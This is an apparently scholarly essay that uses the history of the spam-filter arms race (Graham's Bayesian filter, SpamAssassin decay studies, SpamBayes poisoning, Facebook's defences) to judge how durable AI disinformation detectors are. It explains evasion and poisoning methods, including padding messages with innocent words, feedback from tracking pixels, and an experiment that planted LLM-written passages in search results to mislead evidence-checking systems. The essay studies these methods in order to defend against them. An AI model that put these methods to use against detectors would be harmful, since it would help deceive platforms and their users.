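# What the Spam Filtering Arms Race Predicts for AI-Based Disinformation Detection

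## Spam filters, disinformation detectors and how they go out of date

A spam filter is a program that estimates whether an email is unwanted bulk mail and, if the estimate is high enough, keeps it out of the inbox. Platforms, governments and researchers now build similar programs to detect disinformation, including disinformation spread by states. Spammers and people who spread disinformation can both see what gets through and change what they send, so a detector's accuracy at release is weak evidence of how well it will work once a well-funded opponent has adapted to it. Spam is the obvious precedent to study because spammers and email providers have been adapting to each other since the 1990s, and researchers have documented much of that history.

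*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a review of the field, defines spam as unwanted communication that its sender means to deliver to an indiscriminate target "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery". The intent to get past filters is therefore part of the definition of spam, but not of disinformation. Some people who spread disinformation are trying to get past a detector and some have never thought about one, which is a reason to be careful about describing it in the same terms as spam.

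### Disinformation, influence operations and state actors

Disinformation here means false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "misinformation" as the wider term, for false or misleading information "regardless of intent". Some definitions collected in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) limit it to falsehoods that nobody created to do harm. Under any of these definitions, lying differs from honest error in intent, which the text does not contain. If one person posts a sentence knowing it is false and another posts it believing it is true, a program whose only input is the sentence must give both the same score.

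An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape opinion or attention at home or abroad. The ones discussed here are run or paid for by a state. Such an operation can achieve a lot by promoting true content while hiding who is promoting it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert Russian network that promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively.

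A state actor is a government, one of its agencies, or a contractor it pays. ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019, coordinated the Dmitriev campaign with a Russian public relations firm. Such arrangements make it hard to tell who is acting as part of the state. The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the EU's diplomatic service, mapped about 3,000 of the channels that appeared most often in the manipulation incidents it investigated in 2025. Official state channels and state-controlled outlets made up 9.5% of them, and covert channels with a link to a state another 4.5%. The remaining 86% were "state-aligned", meaning that they fitted a state's network but the EEAS could not attribute them to that state. These shares depend on what the EEAS chose to monitor, but they suggest that finding a covert network and identifying the state behind it are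 separate tasks.

### Four kinds of detector

"Disinformation detection" covers at least four tasks, although the term is usually used as if there were only one. We can infer little about the other tasks from a result for one of them.

Classifiers of false or misleading content learn from examples that people have labelled, and they score a new item by its similarity to those examples. According to *FakeSpotter* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival method, they usually rely on known false claims, recurring narrative templates and signs of a source's credibility. A classifier may therefore flag a true report of a strange event because it resembles past hoaxes, and miss a new lie written in the flat style of a news agency because it resembles nothing in the training set. Wei and colleagues survey a line of work in which language models rewrite a false claim to keep its meaning but remove the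 wording that gave it away.

Detectors of machine-made text and media look for the traces a generator leaves in word choice or pixels. These traces are evidence of an item's origin, not of whether it is false. A charity may use a language model to translate an accurate leaflet, and a propagandist may type lies by hand, so even a perfect detector of synthetic media would flag many honest users and miss lies written by people. How much machine-made and false content overlap in practice depends on what is counted. The EEAS recorded AI-related techniques in 147 of its 540 incidents in 2025, or 27%, up from 41 incidents in 2024. Meta identified generative AI in every covert network in its 2026 report, but it counts whole networks, and one generated profile photo is enough for a network to count as using AI.

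The programs described so far use content signals, meaning evidence in the text, image, audio or video itself. Detectors of inauthentic or coordinated accounts instead use sender signals, meaning who posted an item, from where, and together with whom. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Meta removed a Russian network that had kept dormant Pages, some of them created months earlier and filled with legitimate news. The operators renamed the Pages simultaneously just before the campaign. Each post could have looked normal, but unrelated local news Pages would not all change their names at once. Meta removes such networks for deceiving people about who runs them, regardless of what they post.

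Under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Those totals include all kinds of fake accounts, and an account detector by itself cannot show that a post is false or that a government paid for it. It also has fewer signals to use when the accounts are real. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes an operation in Benin that began with authentic local users running Pages that posed as French. The operation turned to fake and compromised accounts only after Meta had started removing it. Meta maintains that behavioural signals remain effective against operations that use AI, but its evidence comes only from networks it caught and cannot show how many it missed.

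Systems that check a claim against retrieved evidence come closest to what most people imagine a disinformation detector does. They search the web or a database, compare the claim with the documents they find, and return a verdict. They measure agreement between the claim and the documents, which is a good guide to truth when the documents are good. For an event an hour old, there may be no documents, or an opponent may have planted them. To test this weakness, *Drifting Away from Truth* (2025) used a language model to write passages supporting or refuting a news item and inserted them among the top five results from a web search. The study separates errors caused by varying the news item from errors caused by changes in the retrieved evidence. This distinction is useful because a better language model would do little about planted evidence. Similar planting may already be happening outside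 the laboratory. The EEAS reports a suspicion that Portal Kombat, a prolific Russian network of sites, floods the web with multilingual text to influence what AI models learn.

The Dmitriev campaign shows how different these tasks are. Genuine Reuters articles should pass a content classifier, a detector of machine-made text and an evidence checker, and all three results would be correct. Only a detector that examined the accounts promoting the articles could have detected the campaign. If a sincere person writes, in her own words and from her own account, that a herb cures cancer, the evidence checker should flag the claim, but the account detector should not flag her account.

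### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors of all four kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. Cormack uses the term "soft classifier" for a filter that returns a score. Comparing the score with a threshold *t* turns it into a hard classifier, which answers only yes or no. Two numbers then describe its performance: the detection rate, which is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate items it flags.

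Suppose a platform runs a detector over 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are legitimate. The base rate, which is the share of posts that are harmful before any filtering, is 10%. With the threshold at 0.8, the detector flags 80 of the harmful posts and 9 of the legitimate ones, so the detection rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 1%. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.5 without changing the model, the detector flags 95 harmful posts and 90 legitimate ones, which raises the detection rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 10%. A detection rate therefore means very little on its own, since any detector can reach 100% by flagging everything.

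Suppose the opponents in the same example adapt by rewriting their posts, which lowers the posts' scores. At a threshold of 0.8, the detector now flags only 40 of the 100. The false positive rate is still 1%, because legitimate users have changed nothing. The platform can accept missing more disinformation, or it can try to catch 80 again, which might require lowering the threshold to 0.4 and wrongly flagging 135 legitimate posts, or 15%. It may also fail to notice that the detector has become less effective, because the fall in total flags from 89 to 49 could equally mean that there is less disinformation. To tell the difference, somebody has to check a sample of the posts by hand.

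In email, flagging a legitimate message has always been a more serious error than missing spam. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), points out that missed spam is slightly irritating, whereas a filter that deletes a legitimate message may destroy something important without a trace. Designers therefore set their thresholds to protect legitimate mail, and the filters did very well by the measures then in use. One such measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a filter scores a random spam message higher than a random legitimate one. Cormack put typical values at 0.999 or more.

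Cormack also names an assumption behind many such results, which is that spam does not change over time. It comes from tenfold cross-validation, a common test in which researchers split one collection of messages into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, in rotation. Cormack thinks it equally wrong to trust the results without further evidence and to throw them out, since every experiment has some limiting assumption. That seems fair, but a test that makes this assumption cannot show how well a detector will work later, when the messages have changed.

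### Natural and adversarial drift

The technical name for such change is concept drift. If *X* stands for the measurable features of an item and *y* for its true label, then, as *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) writes it, drift has occurred between one time and the next when

P<sub>t</sub>(X, y) ≠ P<sub>t+1</sub>(X, y).

The formula means that the mix of items and labels the detector now encounters differs from the mix it encountered before. It does not specify the cause of the change, though the cause matters a great deal.

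Natural drift is change that would happen even without a detector. Fawcett went through a year of spam week by week, looking for words whose frequency jumped. The word "christmas" jumped late in the year. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted"; the campaign soon abated, and most of the terms peculiar to it stopped being useful for recognising spam. The share of spam also varied, ranging from 32% to 90% of a single user's daily mail during one month-long trial that Fawcett cites. On social media, elections cause much of this drift. Doppelganger, a Russian operation named for its imitations of real news sites and first reported by Meta in 2022, went quiet on Meta's services in late January 2026. It came back in March with the same tactics, now aimed at Hungary, which was about to vote. Hungarian party politics would have been new to a detector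 trained on the operation's French and German themes. The EEAS found that specific events, above all elections and breaking news, set off nearly half of the incidents it recorded.

Adversarial drift is change that opponents make in response to a detector. Fawcett records that when filters began to scan messages for words like "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", which people could read but simple word filters could not match. Some filters then stripped out the stray punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam. Doppelganger's history on Meta's platforms is similar. The operation at first linked to lookalike copies of well-known sites. CyberScoop reports that it switched to redirect links after those domains were flagged and blocked. According to Meta, by early 2025 the operators had stopped linking to outside sites on its apps and were posting images with a few words laid over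 them, probably to avoid automated checks on links and keywords. The motive is Meta's inference, but it is plausible because posts without links can't take readers directly to the operation's sites.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three features of adversarial drift. Only the malicious items change. The change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, because the adversary first probes it to learn what it lets through. The change also always aims to make that classifier fail. The spelling "V.ia.g.ra" has all three features, but the word "Christmas" does not, because honest people also write about Christmas and would do so without any filter.

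Real cases can be harder to interpret. In mid-November 2024, Doppelganger stopped targeting the United States, Ukraine and Poland on Meta's apps. The American election had just ended, which suggests natural drift. But Meta adds that the operation does not seem to have made the same shift on other platforms, and if its interest in Washington had changed, the shift should have appeared on all of them. Comparing platforms with different defences is one of the few ways to infer what the operators would have done without filtering.

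Natural and adversarial drift often occur together. *FakeSpotter* describes content classifiers as losing coverage both when producers adapt their material and when new events create a demand for information that nobody has yet reliably met. The two losses can look alike from inside the detector, but retraining on recent data may not be enough to fix both. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which models filtering as a game between classifier and adversary, explains why. Methods that track concept drift let the data change over time, but they do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". A forecaster of natural drift can study how fast topics moved last year and expect something similar next year. That approach is less suited to adversarial drift, because the new model is one of the causes of next year's data.

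This also limits what we can learn from old data. If a researcher trains a detector on posts from 2024 and tests it on posts from 2025, the result reflects what changed in between, including how operators reacted to the detectors platforms were using at the time. But the operators never faced the researcher's detector. If platforms had been using it, operators might have changed different things, or changed them faster, and the test can't measure that.

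Opponents can attack a detector while it is in use or while it is being trained. Evasion means altering an item so that a trained detector misses it, as with the broken-up drug name. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a detector learns, for instance by sending a filter messages meant to distort its later judgements. NIST, the US standards institute, lists both among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning. Retraining is the usual response to evasion, but it also gives opponents another chance to poison the data.

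There are three competing interpretations of the history of spam filtering. The first is that detectors can keep up with their opponents as long as someone retrains them. The second is that detectors lose ground as imitations become more like genuine content. The third is that spam was contained mainly by checks on senders and enforcement against the people and services behind them, not by content filters. These interpretations differ on how quickly detectors lose accuracy, whether state actors face the costs that spammers faced, and whether reliable labels and tolerable error rates exist for disinformation.

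## How spammers and content filters changed each other, 1998 to 2026

### From hand-written rules to word counts

The earliest content filters were lists of clues that the people writing them had noticed in spam. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending about six months writing such rules. They worked well at first. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules wrongly flagged more legitimate mail.

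The most ambitious rule-based filter was SpamAssassin, a free program by Justin Mason. According to the news site 150sec's history of the contest, SpamAssassin checked each message against hundreds of hand-written rules, and each rule that matched added to the message's score.

Rules like these go out of date unless somebody rewrites them. Finn Brunton's *Spam* (2013) describes an early filter that combined 35 telltale phrases, such as "FREE!", with 20 other features. Its designers assumed that junk mail rarely had attachments, usually went out at night and almost never came from a university address. Within a decade, spammers were attaching files, forging addresses and taking over university accounts, and Brunton considers the list almost entirely wrong. One SpamAssassin rule went out of date even though spammers did nothing to evade it. It treated a date in 2010 as a sign of spam, because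 2010 was far in the future when the developers wrote it, and it was still in use when 2010 arrived.

Graham's alternative was to let a program find the clues by counting words. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a word occurs *b* times in the spam and *g* times in the legitimate mail, its spam probability is

p = (b / n<sub>spam</sub>) / (b / n<sub>spam</sub> + 2g / n<sub>legit</sub>),

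where n<sub>spam</sub> and n<sub>legit</sub> are the numbers of messages. A word that occurs 400 times in the spam and 50 times in the legitimate mail gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.025), or 0.8. Graham doubled *g* on purpose, to protect legitimate mail; without the doubling, the same word would get 0.89. He also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, which means that no single word can settle the matter.

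When a new message arrives, the filter picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them. Four words are enough to show how. In Graham's own mail, the rounded probabilities were 0.99 for "madam", 0.99 for "promotion", 0.08 for "sorry" and 0.15 for "very". For a message with just these four words, the filter multiplies the four probabilities, does the same with their complements (0.01, 0.01, 0.92 and 0.85), and calculates

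P = 0.01176 / (0.01176 + 0.00008) ≈ 0.993.

The calculation is easier to follow as odds. "Madam" and "promotion" each multiply the odds of spam by 99, while "sorry" divides them by 11.5 and "very" by about 5.7, which leaves odds of about 150 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.99, above Graham's threshold of 0.9, so the filter would flag this message. People often describe the filter as adding up evidence because multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

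Computer scientists call this method naive Bayes, "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence. Some of Graham's spam began "Dear Sir or Madam", and "sir" and "madam" would count as two clues even though they come from one greeting. Graham also started from even odds that a message was spam, because the share of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour. That choice matters a lot when harmful messages are rare. If one message in a thousand were spam, the same four words would raise the probability to only about 13%.

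At first, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports that an improved version missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages over a month the following winter. By then, Graham had counted five false alarms among about 7,740 legitimate messages. Two research groups had already tried Bayesian filters in 1998, but the better of the two caught only 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham thinks the most important reason for its weaker results is probably that its designers ignored the headers, the lines at the top of a message that record its sender and route. His own filter counted the words in the headers too. Because the best-known content filter used sender signals from the start, it is hard to say how much of its success came from reading what spammers wrote.

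### Padding, disguise and pictures

Graham predicted that a filter that retrained would soon count misspelled words against spammers, who would then have to make their messages look like the recipient's ordinary mail. An easy way to try this is to add innocent words. "Describe" had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail. Adding it to the four-word message above cuts the message's spam probability from 0.993 to 0.60, below the threshold. Adding "continuation", another 0.01 word, cuts it to 0.02.

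Spammers tried this on a large scale, sometimes hiding hundreds of extra words from the reader. A columnist in the San Francisco Bay Guardian complained of messages full of random quotations from *Beowulf* (*The meaning of spam*, 2006). Most such padding probably achieved little. A word only helps if the recipient's filter associates it with legitimate mail, and "continuation" presumably helped with Graham's filter because he wrote about programming. One spam message got through to him because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and a friend's surname. A spammer who knows nothing about the recipient has to rely on that kind of luck. 150sec reports that the creator of POPFile, another spam filter, showed in 2004 that evasion without feedback succeeded 0.04% of the time.

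Spammers got feedback from tracking pixels, which are invisible images that an email program fetches from the sender's server when someone opens a message. By putting a different pixel in each of thousands of variants, a spammer could learn which ones had reached an inbox and reuse the words that worked. According to 150sec, this feedback reduced the number of words an attack needed from hundreds to fewer than thirty. Email developers responded by blocking the automatic loading of remote images, which is why many programs still ask before showing them.

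Spammers could also test a message before sending it if they had a copy of the filter. Graham mentions a company that would run mail through SpamAssassin and tell the customer whether it would get through. He hoped personal filters would make this impractical, since each would have different probabilities and spammers would have to send real messages to test every change. A social media platform that uses one detector for everyone largely gives up this protection, because disinformation operators can test posts from their own accounts.

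Other tricks exploited the difference between what a filter reads and what a person sees. *A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) lists many that use HTML, the code that controls how a message looks. Spammers split words with invented tags that email programs ignore, wrote letters as numeric codes, hid white text on a white background, or arranged letters in a table that made sense only when read downwards. Some researchers responded by training classifiers on font colour and size, so that attempts to hide text could be used as signs of spam.

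In the mid-2000s many spammers began sending their text as images, which these filters could not read. *How long does a spam run last, anyways?*, a 2006 blog post by a Microsoft employee, describes a shift from text to images over the previous two years, and the security company Kaspersky named graphical spam as the distinguishing feature of 2006. Filter designers added software that reads text in images. Spammers then obscured the letters, and researchers turned to other properties of the image, such as its colours. In one large archive, Jáñez-Martino and colleagues found that the share of spam with attached images rose from 2010 to 2012, fell to 0.06% in 2017 and had risen again by 2019. A filter that had dropped its image checks in 2017 to save computing time would soon have needed them again.

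### Poisoning SpamBayes

SpamBayes, an open-source filter that grew out of Graham's essay, regularly retrained on messages that users had marked as spam or rescued from the junk folder. In 2008, according to 150sec, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker could exploit this by sending spam full of ordinary words such as "meeting", "agenda" and "invoice". The attacker wants these messages to be caught, because once they are in the training data as spam, the filter starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and sends legitimate mail to the junk folder. The user then has to search through that folder or turn the filter off. A narrower version uses only words like "audit" and "reconciliation", so that an accountant's financial reports go to the junk folder.

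Poisoning about 1% of the training data, or roughly 100 messages out of 10,000, was enough to make the filter useless. Graham's formula helps explain why so few were enough, although SpamBayes used a refined version of his method. Suppose a filter has seen 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a certain word occurs once in the spam and ten times in the legitimate mail. Its spam probability is about 0.05. If 100 poisoned messages each contain the word once, the probability rises to 0.83. Most words are rare, so poisoned messages with a large enough vocabulary can raise the spam probabilities of thousands of words at once.

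A defender could test each new message by training the filter with and without it, then discarding the message if it made the filter perform worse on a separate set of mail. Training an extra filter for every incoming email took too much computation to do on a large scale. 150sec names no spam campaign that used poisoning, so the Berkeley experiment is better evidence that filters were vulnerable than that spammers exploited the weakness. Any detector that learns from users' reports could have the same weakness.

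### How fast filters lost their effect

Cormack records a common belief that filtering methods become obsolete as quickly as people invent them. A list of tricks cannot show whether that is true, because it leaves out how many spammers used each trick and for how long. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tried to measure it in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on about 2.2 million messages collected between 1998 and 2010 by spam traps, which are addresses set up to attract spam.

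For each release, the number of new rules that matched the average message peaked around the year of the release and then fell. The 2009 release was the only exception, probably because it was too new for spammers to have reacted. The oldest rules, from 2002, lost their effect more slowly than the others.

For each message, Guerra and colleagues then found which complete ruleset had the most matching rules. The ruleset released in January 2007 was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. They conclude that developers write rules for the spam they have seen, and that spammers start dropping the tactics those rules detect as soon as the rules are public.

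The first half of that conclusion is safer than the second. A ruleset written from 2006 spam will fit that spam better than it fits later spam, even if no spammer looks at the ruleset, so natural drift could produce much of the same pattern. The best match is also a relative measure. The 2009 ruleset, whose developers had seen the spam of 2007 and 2008, could match a message better than the 2007 ruleset even if both would have flagged it easily.

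Another part of the study suggests that this happened often. Guerra and colleagues grouped the messages by which releases flagged them at the usual threshold. One group made up 36% of the archive and almost half of the spam at the end of the period. The releases from 2002 to 2004 flagged no more than 7% of this group, while the 2007 and 2009 releases each flagged about 99%. If we weight all the groups by size, the 2007 release flagged about 80% of the archive and the 2009 release about 87%, compared with 30% to 44% for the four older ones. The 2007 release's ability to recognise spam declined much more slowly than its ranking.

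The experiment has limits besides the grouping. It counts rule matches, which are only a proxy for detection because some rules are worth far more points than others. Guerra and colleagues also switched off the sender blocklists that SpamAssassin normally uses, because they could not recover what those lists had contained in earlier years. A user in 2007 would have had that extra protection. The archive contains only spam, so the study cannot show how many legitimate messages each release would have flagged.

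A filter retrained only on recent data may miss older tactics that spammers return to. The 2009 release dropped 253 older rules. In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 ruleset matched best rose again, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that some spammers had returned to a tactic that the newer release did not detect well. They also found several generations of spam in every year, perhaps because some spammers were still using old bulk-mailing software.

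To measure decay, Jáñez-Martino and colleagues trained filters on five public corpora of mail, then tested each filter on its own corpus, by cross-validation, and on the other four. The table gives the percentage of messages misclassified by one type of filter, a naive Bayes classifier that gives extra weight to distinctive words.

| Trained on | Ling-Spam (2000) | SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | Enron-Spam (2006) | TREC07 (2007) | CSDMC (2010) |
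|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 0.86 | 25.46 | 18.17 | 24.55 | 25.19 |
| SpamAssassin | 13.48 | 2.59 | 24.36 | 24.11 | 11.16 |
| Enron-Spam | 8.02 | 35.72 | 2.45 | 18.32 | 29.19 |
| TREC07 | 5.95 | 15.91 | 16.50 | 3.35 | 14.34 |
| CSDMC | 48.81 | 6.14 | 27.78 | 22.63 | 4.49 |

Every filter had a higher error rate on other corpora than on its own. The Ling-Spam filter's error rate was 0.86% on its own corpus and between 18% and 25% on later mail. The 48.81% in the bottom row also appears in the paper's abstract, and the paper's discussion attributes it to the Ling-Spam filter. According to the paper's tables, it came from testing the CSDMC filter, which was trained on mail from 2010, on mail from 2000. The CSDMC filter's error rate on its own corpus was 4.49%.

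Spammers' tactics explain very little of that failure. The CSDMC filter missed only about one in nine of Ling-Spam's spam messages, but it wrongly flagged 56% of the legitimate ones, which come from a mailing list for linguists. Those false alarms made up about 1,360 of its roughly 1,410 errors. A program that let everything through would have been wrong on just 16.63% of the corpus. The filter mostly failed to recognise legitimate mail of a kind it had never seen, and a disinformation detector can fail the same way when it is first used in a new country or on a new topic.

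The table also makes it hard to separate the effects of source and time. Enron-Spam and TREC07 are only a year apart, yet filters trained on one got 16% to 18% of the other wrong. The SpamAssassin and CSDMC corpora are at least four years apart, but both draw on public forums, and filters trained on either one did much better on the other. These results are good evidence that cross-validation overstates a filter's accuracy, but they are little help in estimating how much accuracy a filter loses per year.

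### Evidence that spam changed slowly

Terry Sullivan, a member of the Anti-Spam Research Group (ASRG), tested the belief that spam is volatile. In his summary, ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), he described about 2,500 messages spanning two and a half years and called the pace of change "glacial". As Guerra and colleagues explain, he recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched and condensed the results into two composite variables. The one that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information in the data, and the one that changed captured 16%.

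The study is small, and its messages seem to have come from the mail of one person, Juntunen (2004), who puts their number at about 12,000. Sullivan measured spam by its SpamAssassin matches, so he would also have missed any new trick that had no rule yet. But SpamAssassin's own developers reported similar evidence. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, Mason (2005) followed a rule that detected an odd format in the markers separating the parts of a message. It matched 17% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. The rule became public in May 2004 and went into a full release that September. Its effectiveness stayed about level until the release and then declined very slowly. In May 2005 it was still catching a good portion of spam.

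150sec's claim that spammers beat hand-written rules within days is therefore too strong as a general statement. But Mason chose this rule to show that some rules last, so it is not typical. He guesses that spammers were slow because many used pirated software and could not get updates, and because SpamAssassin was a less attractive target than the filters at AOL, then a very large email provider, whose customers were more numerous and more gullible. Neither reason is likely to apply to a state that targets a large platform and can pay for its own programmers.

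In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb found that spammers' tricks differ greatly in how long they last. They tracked the share of spam that matched each of 495 SpamAssassin tests. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 48% of the tricks died out, 13% persisted and 39% had more complicated histories. When Irwin and Friedman tried to repeat the study with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, they got 51%, 31% and 18%. Pu and Webb had not published how they sorted the tricks, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own method, which makes the figures for persistent tricks hard to compare. In both studies, about half of the tricks died out.

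Spammers did not necessarily abandon techniques because of filters. HTML obfuscation, for example, began to decline at the end of 2003. Pu and Webb attributed this to better filtering, and Guerra and colleagues thought the timing fitted because SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in the 2004 release. But that release came too late to have started the decline, although other filters might have.

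The lists Guerra and colleagues compiled offer a clue about which spam tricks last. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam before SpamAssassin had a rule against them to 1% afterwards, and a faulty imitation of Outlook's message identifiers fell from 23% to 1%. Five of the ten most persistent features they list concern the greeting a sending computer gives a mail server, which can reveal, for instance, that the computer has a temporary home internet address. Spammers can easily stop using capitals, but they may find it much harder to hide that they are sending mail through hijacked home computers. If that explains why some features lasted longer, the most persistent ones were closer to sender signals than to content.

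Old filters could also keep catching new spam. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues tested twenty filters, all trained on mail from 2000 to 2010, on English-language spam from 2018. The filters caught between 50% and 97% of it. All four filters trained on the 2007 corpus did better on spam from 2018 than on spam from 2010, so their performance did not decline steadily over time.

The top score, however, came from a filter that caught 97% of the 2018 spam but had wrongly flagged 73% of the legitimate mail in the Enron corpus. A filter that flags so much mail will catch most spam from any year, so the score is less impressive than it looks. Another filter trained on the same 2007 mail caught 89% and wrongly flagged 24% of Enron's legitimate messages. Its result is more believable as evidence of lasting skill, but that error rate would still be intolerable in an inbox. The test also used only English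 messages, which were less than 18% of the 2018 archive, so it left out most of the spam.

Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a classifier on each year's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The classifier for 2000 lost accuracy quickly after 2001, perhaps because it had few examples to learn from. Those for 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate across the whole period, and one trained on all the years did even better. But all the legitimate mail came from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, so a classifier can do well on this test for years by learning to recognise Enron's mail. The words that counted most strongly as signs of legitimate mail included "dave" and "daren".

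Different features of spam seem to have changed at different speeds. The Microsoft employee found that one run of messages in September 2004, with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!", lasted nine days, and thought that most runs lasted about a week. Methods of disguise lasted for months or years, and some traces of how spammers sent their mail lasted even longer. A detector that had learned the phrase "Dan Rather" would have been out of date within two weeks, while Mason's rule about message structure was useful for at least a year. How quickly a disinformation detector loses accuracy should likewise depend on whether it has learned this month's story, a style of writing, or something about the operation that is hard to change.

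### What happened to spam

Graham hoped that good filters would make spam unprofitable and that spammers would then stop. Some did. Marketers who claimed that their recipients had signed up were easy to filter, because their messages contained legal notices and instructions for unsubscribing. Brunton credits Graham's idea and new American laws with effectively destroying email spamming as it then existed. But the spammers who carried on were increasingly criminals, who had less reason to include such notices and instructions.

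Spammers also kept sending a great deal of mail. Kaspersky put spam at 70% to 80% of email on the Russian internet in 2006. By 2013, reports of falling volumes had led some people to predict the end of the spam business. Wang, Irani and Pu examined that prediction using fifteen years of spam in *Is Email Business Dying?* and warned that the business was becoming more sophisticated rather than dying. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues cite estimates from Kaspersky and Cisco Talos that, as of June 2021, spam still made up between 50% and 85% of the more than 200 billion emails sent each day. These figures measure what spammers send, and most users see far less. Content filters may have hidden spam from users without doing much to reduce the amount sent, and they worked alongside sender authentication and takedowns of spammers' networks.

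Published research reveals little about how well the content filters at large providers work now. Google and Microsoft seldom publish studies of their systems, for fear of helping spammers. Academic researchers reported accuracies above 90% for most of the filters they published between 2018 and 2020, but they tested them on mail from 2010 or earlier. McMaster University's help page *Spam Cycles* describes ordinary filtering less favorably, telling email users to expect more spam as spammers learn to avoid the filter's clues, and then less when new SpamAssassin rules arrive.

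The newest spam in the filter tests described here dates from 2018, before spammers could cheaply use language models to write fluent messages. In 2003, Graham described the "spam-of-the-future" as a few neutral sentences followed by a link, and one such message had already got past his filter. He expected few people to respond, because a bland note is less enticing than a sales pitch. A language model can write a different and more enticing note for each recipient, without the misspellings and padding that gave earlier spam away. Test results for filters that relied on those clues are a poor guide to how the filters would handle such a message, although its link and the server that sent it would still be evidence.

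## The view that detectors can keep up if they are retrained

"Fighting spam is really an arms race," an engineer wrote in Facebook's *My first year fighting spam* (2012), adding that "keeping up is an absolute necessity". Optimists conclude from the history of spam filtering that keeping up is also possible. On this view, a disinformation detector that stops working after a year fails for the same reason as a spam filter that nobody has updated.

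### The defender's advantages

The fullest statement of this view is *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, engineers who built Facebook's defences against spam, phishing and fake accounts. Their system was checking 25 billion actions a day by March 2011. The paper divides an attack into four phases. During "Attack" and "Detect", the attacker sends messages largely unhindered while the defender notices the campaign and prepares a response. During "Defense" and "Mutate", the response is working, and the attacker has to discover this and find a way around it. The cycle can repeat indefinitely, so the defender tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two until attacking is no longer worthwhile.

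Speed therefore matters more here than in most machine learning. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack that has reached 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack has reached 100,000. In one phishing campaign, their system detected the attack in its eighth hour and then reduced it by returning hijacked accounts to their owners.

They think a platform has two advantages over attackers. It can see everyone's behaviour, so it knows what is normal, and its users constantly provide evidence by reporting messages, deleting posts and turning down friend requests. The platform can also hide its response. Facebook could leave a suspected phisher's messages visible only to the phisher, so that a test from the phisher's own account appeared to succeed. This partly answers the worry that operators can test posts against a platform's single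 detector. Finally, the platform can choose which evidence to rely on. Phishers could easily change their wording, but when Facebook began using IP addresses, they had to send their messages through hijacked computers and proxy networks around the world.

Stein and colleagues describe their own system, and most of their examples involve accounts that attackers had faked or stolen. They are less optimistic about chain letters, which real users repost because they believe them. Of the threats they describe, chain letters are the most like a false story spread by sincere people. Chain letters at times reached 1% to 5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes, and the engineers thought education was the best long-term answer.

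Official bodies also recommend automated detection, mainly because of the scale of disinformation. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024), from the Pentagon's research agency, says that large disinformation campaigns "require computational defenses and automated algorithms" to help people judge what is real. The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025) proposes an early warning system and possible measures to improve the detection and labelling of AI-generated content. EDMO's *Meet the Future of AI 2025* (2026), an event report from the European Digital Media Observatory, describes AI as a "critical enabler" of early detection. A reader can accept all these arguments for having detectors and still doubt that retraining will keep the detectors accurate.

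DARPA's *SemaFor*, the page for its Semantic Forensics programme, concedes that forgers often need few extra resources to fool detectors that look for statistical traces. It proposes looking for errors of meaning instead, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. A forger would then have to get every detail right to escape a defender who needs to find only one mistake, or a very few.

But honest material contains oddities too. If a defender runs 100 independent checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 63% of legitimate items will fail at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63). The defender therefore has to weigh many clues together, and a forgery can contain a few mistakes and still pass. The argument also depends on generators continuing to make such mistakes. Matt Turek, who led the programme, said in DARPA (2021) that it was "currently" very difficult for generators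 to get all the semantics right.

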